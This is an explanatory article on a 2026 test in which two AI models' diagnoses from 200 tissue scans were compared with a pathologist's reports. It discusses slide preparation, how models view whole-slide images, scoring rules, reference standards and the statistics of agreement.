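# A 2026 study comparing two AI models with a pathologist on 200 tissue scans

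## What the study did and what it found

In November 2026 Arina Leiman, a pathologist at the Russian laboratory company Gemotest, described a test in which two AI models tried to diagnose disease from scans of patients' tissue. The researchers compared the AI answers with the written reports of a pathologist, a doctor who makes diagnoses by examining tissue, usually under a microscope. When the AI had only the image, its answer matched the report fully or partly in 8% of cases. Agreement rose to 30% when the researchers named the organ, and to 43% when they added clinical details about the patient. Leiman concluded that it is too early to trust AI fully with diagnosis and that a doctor must check its answers.

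Nearly everything known about the test comes from *Врач Лейман* ("Dr Leiman"), a short item by Белоусова (2026) published on 7 November by RT, a Russian state media outlet. It consists almost entirely of statements by Leiman, the only witness, who spoke of "our experiment" and is therefore an insider. Gemotest is a commercial laboratory that could gain from AI that works and also from a public reminder that doctors are indispensable, so it isn't obvious which way its interest would bias the account. RT does not name the other researchers or say outright that Gemotest ran the test, though "our" strongly suggests it did.

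Searches in Russian and English of news sites, the wider web, PubMed and arXiv found no paper, conference talk or company statement behind the item, so there is currently no methods section to consult. They also returned no pages from Gemotest's website, so they may have missed a notice there.

### From tissue to scan

The 200 scans showed "biopsy and surgical material". According to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the field for computer scientists, a biopsy usually takes a small part of a suspicious area, enough to help settle what it is. A surgical specimen normally contains the whole diseased area, ideally with a margin of healthy tissue. Biopsies may arrive as loose fragments, with little surrounding tissue to orient whoever reads the scan. A removed lung or colon is so large that the laboratory can examine only selected pieces, so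 the scans show the disease only if those pieces contain it.

Tissue begins to break down once it loses its blood supply, so the laboratory soaks it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and hardens it. A pathologist then examines the specimen with the naked eye, describes it and chooses the parts to process. Technicians remove the water with alcohol and xylene, replace it with paraffin wax, and set the tissue in a wax block. A cutting machine called a microtome shaves the block into slices 2 to 5 microns thick (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), which go onto glass slides.

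A slice that thin is almost transparent, so laboratories stain it, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). This turns cell nuclei blue-purple and the rest of the cell, along with the material between cells, pink. Many other stains serve narrower purposes. Immunohistochemistry, for instance, uses antibodies to mark a particular protein, often in brown. RT does not say which stain the test slides had, but H&E is the natural guess.

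Slides are made partly by hand, so they can have flaws. A slice can fold over on itself, an air bubble can sit under the cover glass, and the same stain varies in colour between laboratories and even within one. A model can analyse only the scan it is given, but Dammak and colleagues point out that such flaws seldom stop a pathologist, who can usually ask for a fresh slice from the same block.

A slide scanner photographs the glass slide at high magnification to produce a histological scan, also called a whole-slide image. A scan of a large sample at 40-fold magnification can measure more than 100,000 pixels along each side and take up more than 10 gigabytes. The file stores the image at several resolutions so that a viewer can zoom in and out, as on an online map.

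The researchers used three scanners, and different scanners can produce noticeably different files from the same glass slide. Two scanners may both work at 40-fold magnification, but if one records a pixel for every half micron of tissue and the other a pixel for every quarter micron, the second produces four times as many pixels for the same area. Lens quality also limits sharpness, however many pixels the scanner records. Some scanners photograph the slide in squares and stitch them together, which sometimes leaves faint seams, while others scan it line by line and may leave bands.

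### How a pathologist reads a slide

A pathologist normally starts by reading the referral that arrives with the sample, which gives details such as the patient's age, the symptoms and the reason for the test. Dammak and colleagues say this context anchors the first hypothesis, because a history of smoking or of an earlier cancer changes which diseases the pathologist expects to find. The pathologist also checks that the slide shows the tissue it is supposed to show, which is important with fragmented biopsies.

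The pathologist then begins the main reading, first examining the architecture of the tissue at 2-fold or 4-fold magnification. In a tumour, this means checking whether its edge pushes neatly against the surrounding tissue or grows into it, and looking for areas of dead tissue and places where cells crowd together. In tissue without a tumour, the pathologist looks for patterns such as scarring, inflammation or wasting, and checks whether there is enough material to judge. At 20-fold or 40-fold magnification, the pathologist examines single cells to see whether the nuclei look abnormal, how many cells are dividing, and what kinds of inflammatory cell are present. If doubt remains, the pathologist can order further stains.

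The pathologist's report is a written diagnosis that combines the microscopic findings with the clinical details and the naked-eye description. Pathologists often use phrases like "suggestive of" or "consistent with" to tell the treating doctor how sure they are, and they may list alternative diagnoses or propose more tests. Anyone scoring whether an AI answer matches the report has to decide how to treat this hedging.

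The AI scored 8% in image-only mode, which is an odd test condition compared with this routine. The model receives a scan without the name of the organ or any information about the patient, both of which a pathologist ordinarily has before looking.

### How a model takes in a scan

RT refers only to "two AI models" and a "neural network". The models were presumably multimodal, meaning they accept images and text together and answer in text, since the researchers could give them the organ and the clinical details alongside the image. ChatGPT is a familiar example of a general-purpose multimodal model.

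No such model can take in ten billion pixels at once. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways around this. The crudest is to shrink the whole scan to a thumbnail of about 1,000 pixels on each side. On a scan 100,000 pixels wide, at a quarter of a micron per pixel, each thumbnail pixel covers about 24 microns of tissue, which is wider than a typical cell nucleus. The thumbnail preserves some of the tissue's architecture but loses the cellular detail that a pathologist looks for at 40-fold magnification.

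Another way is to cut the scan into small squares, called tiles or patches, and show the model some of them. In one common set-up, which Buckley and colleagues used as a baseline, software picks 30 patches at random from the areas with tissue, the model gives a separate answer for each, and the majority answer is used. The patches show good detail, but each is only about a tenth of a millimetre across. Thirty of them cover less than one square millimetre, so they can easily miss a small tumour. Some models made specially for pathology take in many more patches and condense them into a single numerical summary of the slide, which risks losing detail.

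Buckley and colleagues' own method, GIANT, comes closer to what a pathologist does. The model first gets the thumbnail, with guide marks for orientation. It writes down its reasoning and chooses a rectangle to view. A program cuts that rectangle out of the full scan and returns it at a readable size, and the model chooses again, using everything it has seen so far. When the team tried settings from 1 to 25 looks, accuracy across its tasks was highest at 20.

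Letting the model choose where to look adds the risk that it will choose badly. Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026), in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, saw this happen when they gave 35 slides of tumours and tumour-like growths from animals, mostly dogs, to two AI agents, which are models that can operate a web browser by themselves. The agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0 in its agent mode and Surfer, from the company H. Both could use the online slide viewer without much trouble, but in many cases they gave a diagnosis without inspecting the most relevant parts of the slide, and they never declined to answer.

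This small pilot is also the published study closest in design to the Gemotest test. With the scan alone, ChatGPT named the right diagnosis in 5.7% of cases and Surfer in 2.9%. When the prompt also gave the organ and the animal's species, breed, age and sex, the figures rose to 28.6% and 8.6%. ChatGPT's improvement is close to the rise from 8% to 30% that Leiman reported when the researchers named the organ, which makes the Russian figures easier to believe. But the similarity is limited evidence, because the pilot used only 35 slides and ChatGPT went from two correct diagnoses to ten. The slides were also teaching cases chosen for being characteristic, and a correct diagnosis is a stricter measure than a full or partial match.

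RT does not report how the two models in the Gemotest test received the scans, which is a serious omission. If the models saw only thumbnails, the 8% result is weak evidence of how well they could do with a detailed view of the cells. If they examined twenty areas of their choice up close, the same result would count much more heavily against them.

### The test and its results

According to Белоусова, the researchers ran two experiments on the 200 scans and compared both models' answers with the pathologist's reports. In one experiment, the models assessed the samples in three ways: from the images alone, with the organ named, and with clinical data from the referral. The researchers digitised the slides on three scanners.

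The three percentages belong to those three modes. The clinical data seem to have been provided in addition to the organ's name, since RT writes of "adding" them, but RT doesn't say so explicitly. RT ties the modes to one experiment without saying how many of the 200 scans that experiment used. If all 200 went through every mode, then 8%, 30% and 43% correspond to 16, 60 and 86 scans.

Leiman concluded that knowing where a sample came from and why it was examined can noticeably improve a model's answers. Closer agreement with the pathologist's report does not necessarily mean, however, that the model read the tissue better. Leiman also said that the neural network erred in "a number of cases" even with the additional information. That phrase understates the result, since 57% of the answers in the best of the three modes did not match the pathologist's report even in part. Whether all of these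 were the AI's mistakes depends on how far the report can serve as the standard.

A model could also give different answers for the same sample when it was scanned on different devices. RT does not report how often this happened, or whether the answers differed only in wording or on whether the patient had cancer. The consequences for a laboratory would vary greatly depending on both.

Leiman concluded from these results that the doctor should check the AI's conclusion against the clinical picture and the examination findings, and should make the final decision. Leiman also saw potential for AI as an assistant "that offers additional options to check", since it can suggest hypotheses the doctor might have overlooked.

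The test as described supports the first part of Leiman's view better than the second. Agreement of 43% at best is a good reason to check the AI's output. But RT does not report that anyone measured whether doctors who saw the AI's suggestions caught things they would otherwise have missed. The scoring may even have hidden such cases, because a correct suggestion that the pathologist had missed would count as a mismatch with the pathologist's report. The second, more hopeful part of Leiman's view is a professional opinion that may be sound, but the published figures neither support nor undermine it.

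### What the press made of it

Other Russian outlets picked up the story the same day, but none of the coverage found adds any facts to RT's. *Врач Лейман* (2026), from the southern Russian news site Южный федеральный, closely paraphrases RT's report, including its statement that the three modes belonged to one of the two experiments.

Lenta.ru's *Врач оценила возможность полностью полагаться на ИИ в медицинской диагностике* (2026) ("A doctor assessed whether medical diagnosis can rely fully on AI") departs further from RT's item. It omits RT's mention of two experiments and applies the three modes to the whole study, so a reader would assume all 200 scans went through all three. It also reports Leiman as saying that the technology is not ready for "full autonomy" in making diagnoses. That phrase does not appear in RT's item, which discusses whether to trust AI fully and does not describe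 any trial of a system working without a doctor.

Lenta.ru also writes that the algorithms' "accuracy" depended directly on the amount of context. RT reports agreement, the share of AI answers that fully or partly matched one doctor's reports. Accuracy would be the share of answers that were right about the patient, and measuring it would require knowing that the doctor's reports were right. The two are easy to confuse, so anyone quoting the study should use RT's wording.

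### What is missing

RT does not give the models' names or versions. They might be general-purpose chatbots or systems made for pathology, and a result for one kind does not apply to the other. RT also does not give each model's own result. When discussing the answers, Leiman mostly refers to "the model", although the researchers tested two, so the 8%, 30% and 43% could be an average, a pooled count or the figures for one model. An average or pooled count could hide a large difference between the two. In Aubreville and colleagues' pilot, the two systems' results were 28.6% and 8.6% once they had the organ and the animal's details.

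The date of the work is missing too. RT published its item in November 2026, but the researchers may have run the models months or even years before. General-purpose models change quickly, so the results may not reflect what AI can do with a tissue scan today.

The 200 scans may not have come from 200 patients, or even 200 slides. If the laboratory had scanned each slide on all three machines and counted every scan, the total would be a multiple of three, which 200 is not. So either only some of the slides went through more than one scanner, or the researchers dropped some scans, or "200" counts samples and there were more image files. It is unclear from RT's wording which of these happened. This affects how much evidence the study provides, because three scans of one slide are much weaker evidence of a model's general ability than scans from three patients.

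The mix of organs and diagnoses is also unknown. A set of common stomach biopsies would be a much easier test than a set full of rare tumours, and naming the organ would help more with one than with the other. RT does not say whether the pathologist's reports drew on information the models were not given. *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025), which presents an open model trained on slides and their clinical reports, describes such a mismatch. The reports often refer to several slides and stains, but the model is given a single H&E slide.

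There is no separate result for the second experiment. That experiment may have been the comparison of scanners, which would fit the order of RT's account, but that is a guess.

RT also mentions no human comparison under the same conditions. Aubreville and colleagues asked a second pathologist to diagnose their slides with the same limited information as the AI agents. That pathologist was right in 85.7% of cases from the scan alone and in 88.6% when also given the organ and the animal's details, so the scans evidently held enough information for an expert to diagnose most cases. Without a similar comparison for the Gemotest figures, it is unclear how much of the 92% disagreement in image-only mode came from the models and how much from a task that would have been hard for a doctor too.

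The missing detail that most affects how to read the three percentages is the split between full and partial matches. RT adds the two together and does not say what counted as partial. In the animal pilot, ChatGPT was correct in 5.7% of cases when given only the scan. In another 5.7% it was wrong about whether the growth was benign or malignant, and in 2.9% it had the wrong subtype. Counting those near misses as partial matches would raise the result to 14.3%, two and a half times as high. The 43% in the Gemotest test could be mostly correct diagnoses, or mostly answers that named the right family of disease but were wrong about the part that decides the treatment.

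## Scoring AI answers against a pathologist's report

Leiman's team treated a pathologist's reports as the correct answers, known as the reference standard. All three of RT's percentages depend on those reports. If a report was wrong, a correct AI answer could be scored as wrong, and an AI answer with the same mistake would count as a match.

### One doctor's report or a panel's verdict

Белоусова mentions no second reader, so the reference was probably the ordinary report that one pathologist had written for the patient. Such reports exist for every laboratory sample and cost nothing extra, but another competent pathologist would sometimes write something different about the same slide. Researchers with more time and money therefore ask several pathologists to diagnose each case independently, then take the majority view or have the panel discuss disputed cases until they agree.

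Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, measured how often such a panel would overrule the original diagnosis. Eight German university hospitals supplied 792 skin lesions removed because doctors suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The hospitals collected the lesions in the order they came in, rather than choosing easy or hard cases. Eight experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, examined every scan along with basic facts about the patient and the lesion. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, melanoma that has not yet grown into the deeper skin, a harmless mole, or something else.

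All eight experts chose the same group in 424 cases (53.5%), and at least five agreed in 90.9% of cases. The panel's verdict differed from the hospital's diagnosis in 118 cases (14.9%), and in 11 of those all eight experts disagreed with the hospital. The experts had the most trouble with early disease, agreeing unanimously on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas.

The panel disagreed with 14.9% of the hospitals' diagnoses, but the hospitals weren't necessarily wrong in all of those cases. The panel had more doctors, but they saw only the routine stain, while a hospital pathologist could order others. At one hospital that routinely used extra stains on suspicious lesions and required a second doctor to confirm every melanoma, the panel disagreed with just 5.7% of diagnoses, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to judge. In 72 cases, or 9% of the lesions,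 no five experts agreed, so the reference diagnosis was the opinion of the panel's most experienced member. That member diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, and 37 of the 72 lesions received that label.

Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding cases on which pathologists disagree. *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis* excluded such cases when comparing cell samples read on a screen with those read under a microscope, and found about 95% agreement. The paper acknowledges that the exclusions may have inflated that figure. If the Gemotest researchers dropped any disputed or unclear samples, their results could also be inflated.

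An agreement score depends at least as much on the mix of cases as on whose diagnosis counts as correct. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each diagnosed a set of 60 breast biopsies, and their diagnoses matched the consensus of three specialists 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a borderline condition in which cells are abnormal but not cancerous and the risk of cancer is higher. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases. A later analysis weighted the results to the mix of biopsies doctors see in practice and estimated that the specialists would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. Both figures come from the same pathologists,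 so the difference is entirely due to the mix of cases.

The three specialists agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies before they met to discuss them. In 17 of the 240 cases, they disagreed at first and then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the most common one among the participants. Elmore and colleagues checked whether the result depended on these cases by repeating their analysis, once with the participants' most common diagnosis as the reference and once without the cases. Anyone who has kept the individual answers can take the same sensible precaution.

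Errors in the pathologist's reports may account for some of the mismatches in the Gemotest result, but they are a poor explanation for most of them. If the reports were wrong in 15% of cases, roughly the rate at which the melanoma panel overruled the hospitals, and the AI was right in all of those cases, correcting the reports would raise agreement in the best mode from 43% to 58%. That would still leave 42% of answers without even a partial match. Both assumptions are generous to the AI, since lesions suspected of being melanoma are harder to diagnose than most routine samples, and a model that often errs is unlikely to be right in exactly the cases where the pathologist was wrong.

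### Ten AI models and three pathologists

Researchers can also compare AI models with doctors without assuming that either is correct. McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues did this in *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing Human Epidermal Growth Factor*, using 1,124 scans from 733 breast cancer patients. The task was to score HER2, a protein on the surface of cells that helps drive the growth of some tumours. A laboratory stains a slice of the tumour for the protein, and a pathologist scores it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ according to how strong and complete the staining looks.

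The score affects treatment. HER2 drugs used to be for patients with a score of 3+, or 2+ with a positive genetic test. Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds* explains that American patients with a score of 1+ have also been able to receive one such drug, Enhertu, since 2022. The boundary between 0 and 1+ therefore now affects which drugs a patient can receive.

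Seven of the ten models gave scores on the four-step scale, and three breast pathologists scored the same samples. The figures below come from Stewart's presentation of the results, *Digital and Computational Pathology Tool Harmonization (PATH) Project*. Each is a median over all possible pairs. Kappa, which is explained later in this section, measures agreement after discounting the agreement due to chance.

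| Who is compared | Pairs | Same score on the four-step scale | Kappa | Agreement on 3+ or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with each other | 21 | 65.1% | 0.51 | 97.3% |
| Models with pathologists | 21 | 65.1% | 0.51 | 96.7% |
| Pathologists with each other | 3 | 70.4% | 0.57 | 96.6% |

Any score against a single pathologist should be reported with the rate at which pathologists agree with each other. The HER2 readers matched each other 70% of the time, so a model that matched one of them 65% of the time would do almost as well as another pathologist. The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to the Gemotest test, because the HER2 readers chose among four ordered scores under a shared guideline, while the Gemotest models had to name a disease. The figure also comes from only three pathologists at one institution.

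Agreement among scorers doesn't prove that their score is correct. Stewart lists four samples to which all the models gave one score and all the pathologists gave another. On 32 other samples, one model gave a score of 0 and another gave 3+, the opposite ends of the scale. A pathologist re-examined about 50 of the disputed slides and, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging*, found borderline staining and tumours that varied from one region to another. For the low scores, there may not be a correct answer yet. ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models* quotes the researchers as saying that these levels have no universally accepted reference standard.

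### The doctor's extra information

The pathologist probably used more information than a single scan. A report on a removed piece of colon might describe how deep the tumour grew and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, and those findings may come from a dozen slides. A model given one scan can't reproduce them, even if it interprets that scan accurately.

Some diagnoses also need more than the routine stain. Immunohistochemistry can show which organ a spreading cancer came from, and certain tumours are named after a genetic change that ordinary stains don't show. In the remote service described in *Fifth generation telepathology systems*, pathologists signed out 1,650 of 1,815 cases directly and held back the other 165 (9%) for a specialist or further tests. The proportion can be much higher in a collection with many rare diseases. In *CaseScope*, a set of test cases for AI models, Zhang,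 Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated only 194 of their 436 teaching cases as fully diagnosable from the routine stain.

If the pathologist identified a disease with a genetic test, a model shown only the routine stain can match the report only by making a well-informed guess. A fairer scorer would accept the best diagnosis that the image supports, such as "kidney cancer, type to be confirmed". Another solution is to compare the model with people who are given the same information, as Aubreville and colleagues did in their animal pilot. Elmore and colleagues' participants worked under similar conditions, with one slide per case, the woman's age and the type of biopsy.

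In the Gemotest test, the third mode removed part of the inequality by giving the models clinical data from the referral, but apparently not extra slides or stains. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the 43% figure is used. A laboratory can use it as it stands to estimate how one of these models would perform with one scan and the referral, because patients need a correct diagnosis regardless of how much information the model had. The figure is probably too low as a measure of how well the models interpret tissue.

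### What counts as a match

Even with a perfect reference standard, someone has to decide whether an answer matches it. In an invented example, the report reads "moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma of the colon". Carcinoma is cancer that starts in the cells lining an organ or gland, and adenocarcinoma is the kind that forms glands. "Moderately differentiated" is a grade meaning that the tumour still partly resembles normal tissue.

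Suppose three AI models answer "adenocarcinoma", "carcinoma" and "adenoma with high-grade dysplasia". An adenoma is a benign growth, and high-grade dysplasia means that its cells look very abnormal but have not invaded the tissue beneath. Such a growth isn't cancer yet but can become cancer. The table shows how each answer scores under six rules.

| Rule | "Adenocarcinoma" | "Carcinoma" | "Adenoma with high-grade dysplasia" | Total |
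|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, including organ and grade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Exact match on the type of disease | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Half credit for a related disease | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 of 3 |
| Four-step credit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 of 3 |
| Any resemblance counts as a match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Likely harm to the patient | None | Minor | Serious | 1 dangerous miss |

The same three answers score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the scoring rule. The strictest rule is too strict here, because "adenocarcinoma" gives the treating doctor most of what matters. Exact matching works better when the model picks from a list, as in the diagnostic task in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*, because the list limits how vague an answer can be.

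The half-credit row follows Zhang and colleagues, who give a full point for the right disease or an accepted synonym and half a point for another disease in the same family. The table counts "carcinoma" as close enough for half a point. Two automatic graders score each answer, and the final score is the higher of the two grades. One grader matches the answer against a catalogue of diseases and gives no half point if the answer belongs to a different class of behaviour, such as benign instead of malignant. The table therefore gives the adenoma 0. It might score higher in practice, because the other grader is a language model that does not apply this fixed rule.

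The four-step row uses a scale from *LoC-Path* (2025), which describes a model for whole-slide images. An AI judge awards 1 for a completely correct statement, 0.7 for a mostly correct one, 0.3 for one that covers the point but has errors in its core content, and 0 for a completely wrong one. The instructions give mistakes in the degree of differentiation and mistakes about malignancy as examples of core errors. An answer that calls a moderately differentiated cancer poorly differentiated gets only the grade wrong, but it would earn the same 0.3 as one that calls the cancer an adenoma, which tells the doctor that the patient doesn't have invasive cancer.

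A rule based on harm scores an answer by what would happen if the treating doctor acted on it. "Adenocarcinoma" would lead to much the same care as the full report. "Carcinoma" would cause some delay while the laboratory worked out the type. If the answer were "adenoma with high-grade dysplasia", the doctor might only remove the growth and schedule a check-up, and the cancer could spread in the meantime. A doctor who had seen an obvious tumour during the examination would probably question that answer and take another biopsy, but scorers shouldn't assume this.

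RT's phrase "fully or partly" is consistent with several of these rules. Suppose two models each match 86 of 200 reports fully or partly. The first names the disease correctly in 80 cases and gives a vague but safe answer in 6. The second names it correctly in 20 cases and partly matches the report in 66, but in 40 of those 66 it calls a cancer benign. Both models score 43%, although no laboratory would want a model that mislabels so many cancers.

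Studies of human pathologists often separate the categories for this reason. *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review* compared the first diagnosis of 366 sarcomas, a rare group of cancers, with a later central review. The two agreed fully in 54% of cases, partly in 27% and not at all in 19%. Combining full and partial agreement, as RT does, would give 81% and hide the fact that the review fully confirmed just over half of the original diagnoses.

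Pooling partial and complete agreement is easier to defend when "partly" has a medical definition. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* combined 24 studies that compared diagnoses from a microscope with diagnoses from scans. Complete agreement was 92%, and overall agreement was 98.3% when the reviewers included differences of no clinical significance. They counted major disagreements separately and found 546 across 21 studies.

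The telepathology service also separated major from minor discrepancies. For urinary and genital samples, 7.7% of cases had a major discrepancy and 2.3% a minor one. For bone and soft tissue, 1.1% had a major discrepancy and 5.7% a minor one. The total disagreement rates were fairly similar, at 9.9% and 6.9%, even though major discrepancies were more than six times as common in the urinary and genital samples.

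Zhang and colleagues calculate a critical miss rate, the share of cancers, including early ones that are not yet invasive, that a model calls benign or free of tumour. The rate measures the most frightening error, and its denominator includes only cancers, so many easy benign cases can't dilute it. But a model that called everything cancer would have a critical miss rate of zero and would lead to surgery on healthy people, so the rate should be reported with a count of false alarms.

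The score also depends on how many guesses a model makes. Zhang and colleagues ask each model for one diagnosis and two alternatives, and they report separately how often the first choice is right and how often any of the three is. Chatbots often list several possibilities. If the Gemotest scorers gave partial credit whenever the right disease appeared in such a list, a model could have raised its score just by writing longer lists.

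A person who knows that an answer came from the mode with clinical data may read it more charitably, so the scorer should not know the mode. Automatic grading removes that bias but can still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic grades against blinded grades for 297 answers, the two agreed exactly in 80.5% of cases, and the automatic grades were about a third lower on average. Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues (2026), in *WILSON*, used automatic scores and also asked five board-certified pathologists to rate the descriptions that their model and its competitors wrote. Automatic scores that count shared words are especially risky for diagnoses, because "invasive cancer present" and "no invasive cancer present" differ by only one word.

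### Agreement by chance

Two readers will agree on some cases by luck, especially if one answer is much commoner than the others. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

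Suppose a doctor and a model each sort 100 biopsies into "cancer" and "no cancer", and each says "cancer" 10 times. They both say "no cancer" in 82 cases and both say "cancer" in 2, so they agree on 84%. By chance they would both say "no cancer" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "cancer" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes pₑ 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If the doctor was right, the model missed eight of the ten cancers despite agreeing with the doctor in 84% of cases.

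The HER2 project's conference poster, *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing HER2 in Breast Cancer*, includes a full table of the scores that two of the models gave to 1,110 samples. They gave the same score in 514 cases, or 46%. Agreement expected by chance would be 26%, so kappa is low, at about 0.28. The second model gave the higher score in 575 of the 596 disagreements, so the two models seem to use different cutoffs between scores. When the scores are reduced to 3+ or not 3+, the models agree on 98% of samples and kappa rises to about 0.91.

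Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3+ the same as one between 0 and 1+. Weighted versions penalise large gaps more, which suits ordered scales such as HER2 scores or tumour grades. Another version measures agreement among more than two readers. It was 0.70 for Haggenmüller and colleagues' eight experts across all their cases, but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma.

Kappa for the Gemotest test cannot be calculated from three percentages, because it requires a table of every answer against every report. In a varied set of diseases, two readers would rarely name the same disease by chance. If a third of the samples had shown the same common condition, however, a model that named it every time would have scored 33% with a kappa of 0. That score is higher than the one RT gives for the mode with the organ named.

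### How many cases stand behind the percentages

A percentage from a limited number of cases has a margin of error. Calculating it requires the number of independent cases, which RT's account doesn't make clear. Two assumptions give a reasonable range. One is that the 200 scans came from 200 unrelated samples, each of which gave one answer in each mode. The other is that about 67 slides were each scanned on all three machines, with one scan dropped.

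The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin around a proportion, and it behaves well even when the proportion is small:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the study many times with new samples of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table gives the number of matches and the interval for each mode.

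| Mode | If there were 200 independent samples | If there were 67 slides, each scanned three times |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 16 matches, 5–13% | 5 matches, 3–16% |
| Organ named | 60 matches, 24–37% | 20 matches, 20–42% |
| Clinical details added | 86 matches, 36–50% | 29 matches, 32–55% |

With 200 samples, the intervals for the last two modes just overlap, at 36–37%. It is tempting to conclude that the rise from 30% to 43% might be luck, but that comparison is the wrong one. The same samples went through both modes, so what matters is how many individual samples changed from a mismatch to a match or the other way round. McNemar's test uses only those samples. If b samples gained a match when the researchers added clinical details and c samples lost one, the statistic is

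(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the clinical details made no real difference, gains and losses would be about equally common, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally call a result above 3.84 significant.

RT doesn't report b or c, but the totals are enough to test for significance. Matches rose from 60 to 86, so b − c is 26. The number of changed samples, b + c, is largest if all 60 original matches were lost and 86 new ones gained, for a total of 146. The statistic is then 26² / 146, or about 4.6, which is above the threshold. Any overlap between the two sets of matches makes b + c smaller and the statistic larger, up to 26 if no sample lost its match. So if the 200 samples are independent, the rise from 30% to 43% is significant whatever the overlap. The earlier rise, from 8% to 30%, is clearly significant on the same assumption, with a statistic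 of at least 25.

With 67 slides, the matches rise from 20 to 29, a gain of 9. If all 20 original matches were lost when the models received more information, 49 slides changed and the statistic is 81 / 49, or about 1.7, well short of the 3.84 threshold. If none were lost, the statistic is 9. The result passes the threshold only if six or fewer were lost, or four or fewer under an exact version of the test, which is better suited to such small numbers. Clinical details would presumably spoil few correct answers, so the rise could well be significant here too, but we can no longer be sure of that from the published figures. The evidence is stronger for the rise from image-only mode to the mode with the organ named, because going from 5 matches to 20 gives a statistic of at least 9.

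Counting 67 slides instead of 200 scans assumes that the three scans of a slide always succeed or fail together. Leiman said that answers could differ between scanners, so three scans of one slide would provide somewhat more information than one. By a common approximation, the scans are worth 200 / (1 + 2r) independent samples, where r is the correlation between results from the same slide. This gives 67 samples if r is 1 and 100 if r is 0.5. With 100 samples, the worst-case statistic for the rise from 30% to 43% is about 2.3, still below the threshold. The same issue arises if the percentages pool both AI models' answers. Each mode would then have 400 answers, but two answers about the same tissue aren't two independent cases.

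Researchers with the raw data can check such things easily. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, 54 patients each contributed two lesions, which slightly broke the assumption of independence behind the intervals. When the researchers recalculated kappa on the largest set of fully independent cases, it fell by at most 0.011. For the Gemotest test, knowing the number of separate patients and the values of b and c would be enough to replace the worst cases above with a definite answer.

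## Why naming the organ and giving clinical details raised agreement

The scans were the same in all three Gemotest modes, and only the accompanying text changed. Agreement rose from 8% to 43% with the added text. The text may have helped the models interpret the tissue, as it helps a doctor. It may also have helped them guess, because a model given a stomach sample from a patient with heartburn can name the most common diagnosis for such patients without using the scan. Either would raise agreement, and it is unclear from the three percentages alone which contributed more.

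### Reading and guessing

Context helps in reading a scan because the same appearance can mean different things in different organs. Goblet cells, which produce mucus, are normal in the lining of the bowel, but in the lower oesophagus they are a sign of Barrett's oesophagus, a change that raises the risk of cancer. A pathologist who isn't told which organ a fragment came from may see the goblet cells clearly and still be unable to name the disease.

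Guessing relies on the prior, which is the probability of each diagnosis before anyone looks at the tissue. Bayes' rule describes how a finding in the tissue should change that probability:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

Suppose a laboratory receives equal numbers of biopsies from four organs. For each organ, 70% of the samples have a benign condition found only in that organ, and the other 30% have a cancer found only there. The only useful clue in the tissue is a cluster of abnormal cells, which appears in 80% of the cancers and 10% of the benign samples. These numbers are invented.

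If a stomach biopsy shows the cluster, the probability of stomach cancer is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 77%. If the cluster is absent, the probability is 9%. A model that reads the tissue therefore answers "cancer" when the cluster is present and names the benign condition otherwise, which is right in 87% of cases. A model that only guesses names the benign condition every time and is right in 70%. If neither model is given the organ or can recognise it from the scan, each has to pick one of the four organs, and its score falls to a quarter of its previous value.

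| | Scan only | Scan and organ's name | Organ's name and blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads | 22% | 87% | 70% |
| Model that guesses | 18% | 70% | 70% |

Naming the organ quadruples both scores. The guessing model would look like a fairly good diagnostician at 70%, and it would miss every cancer.

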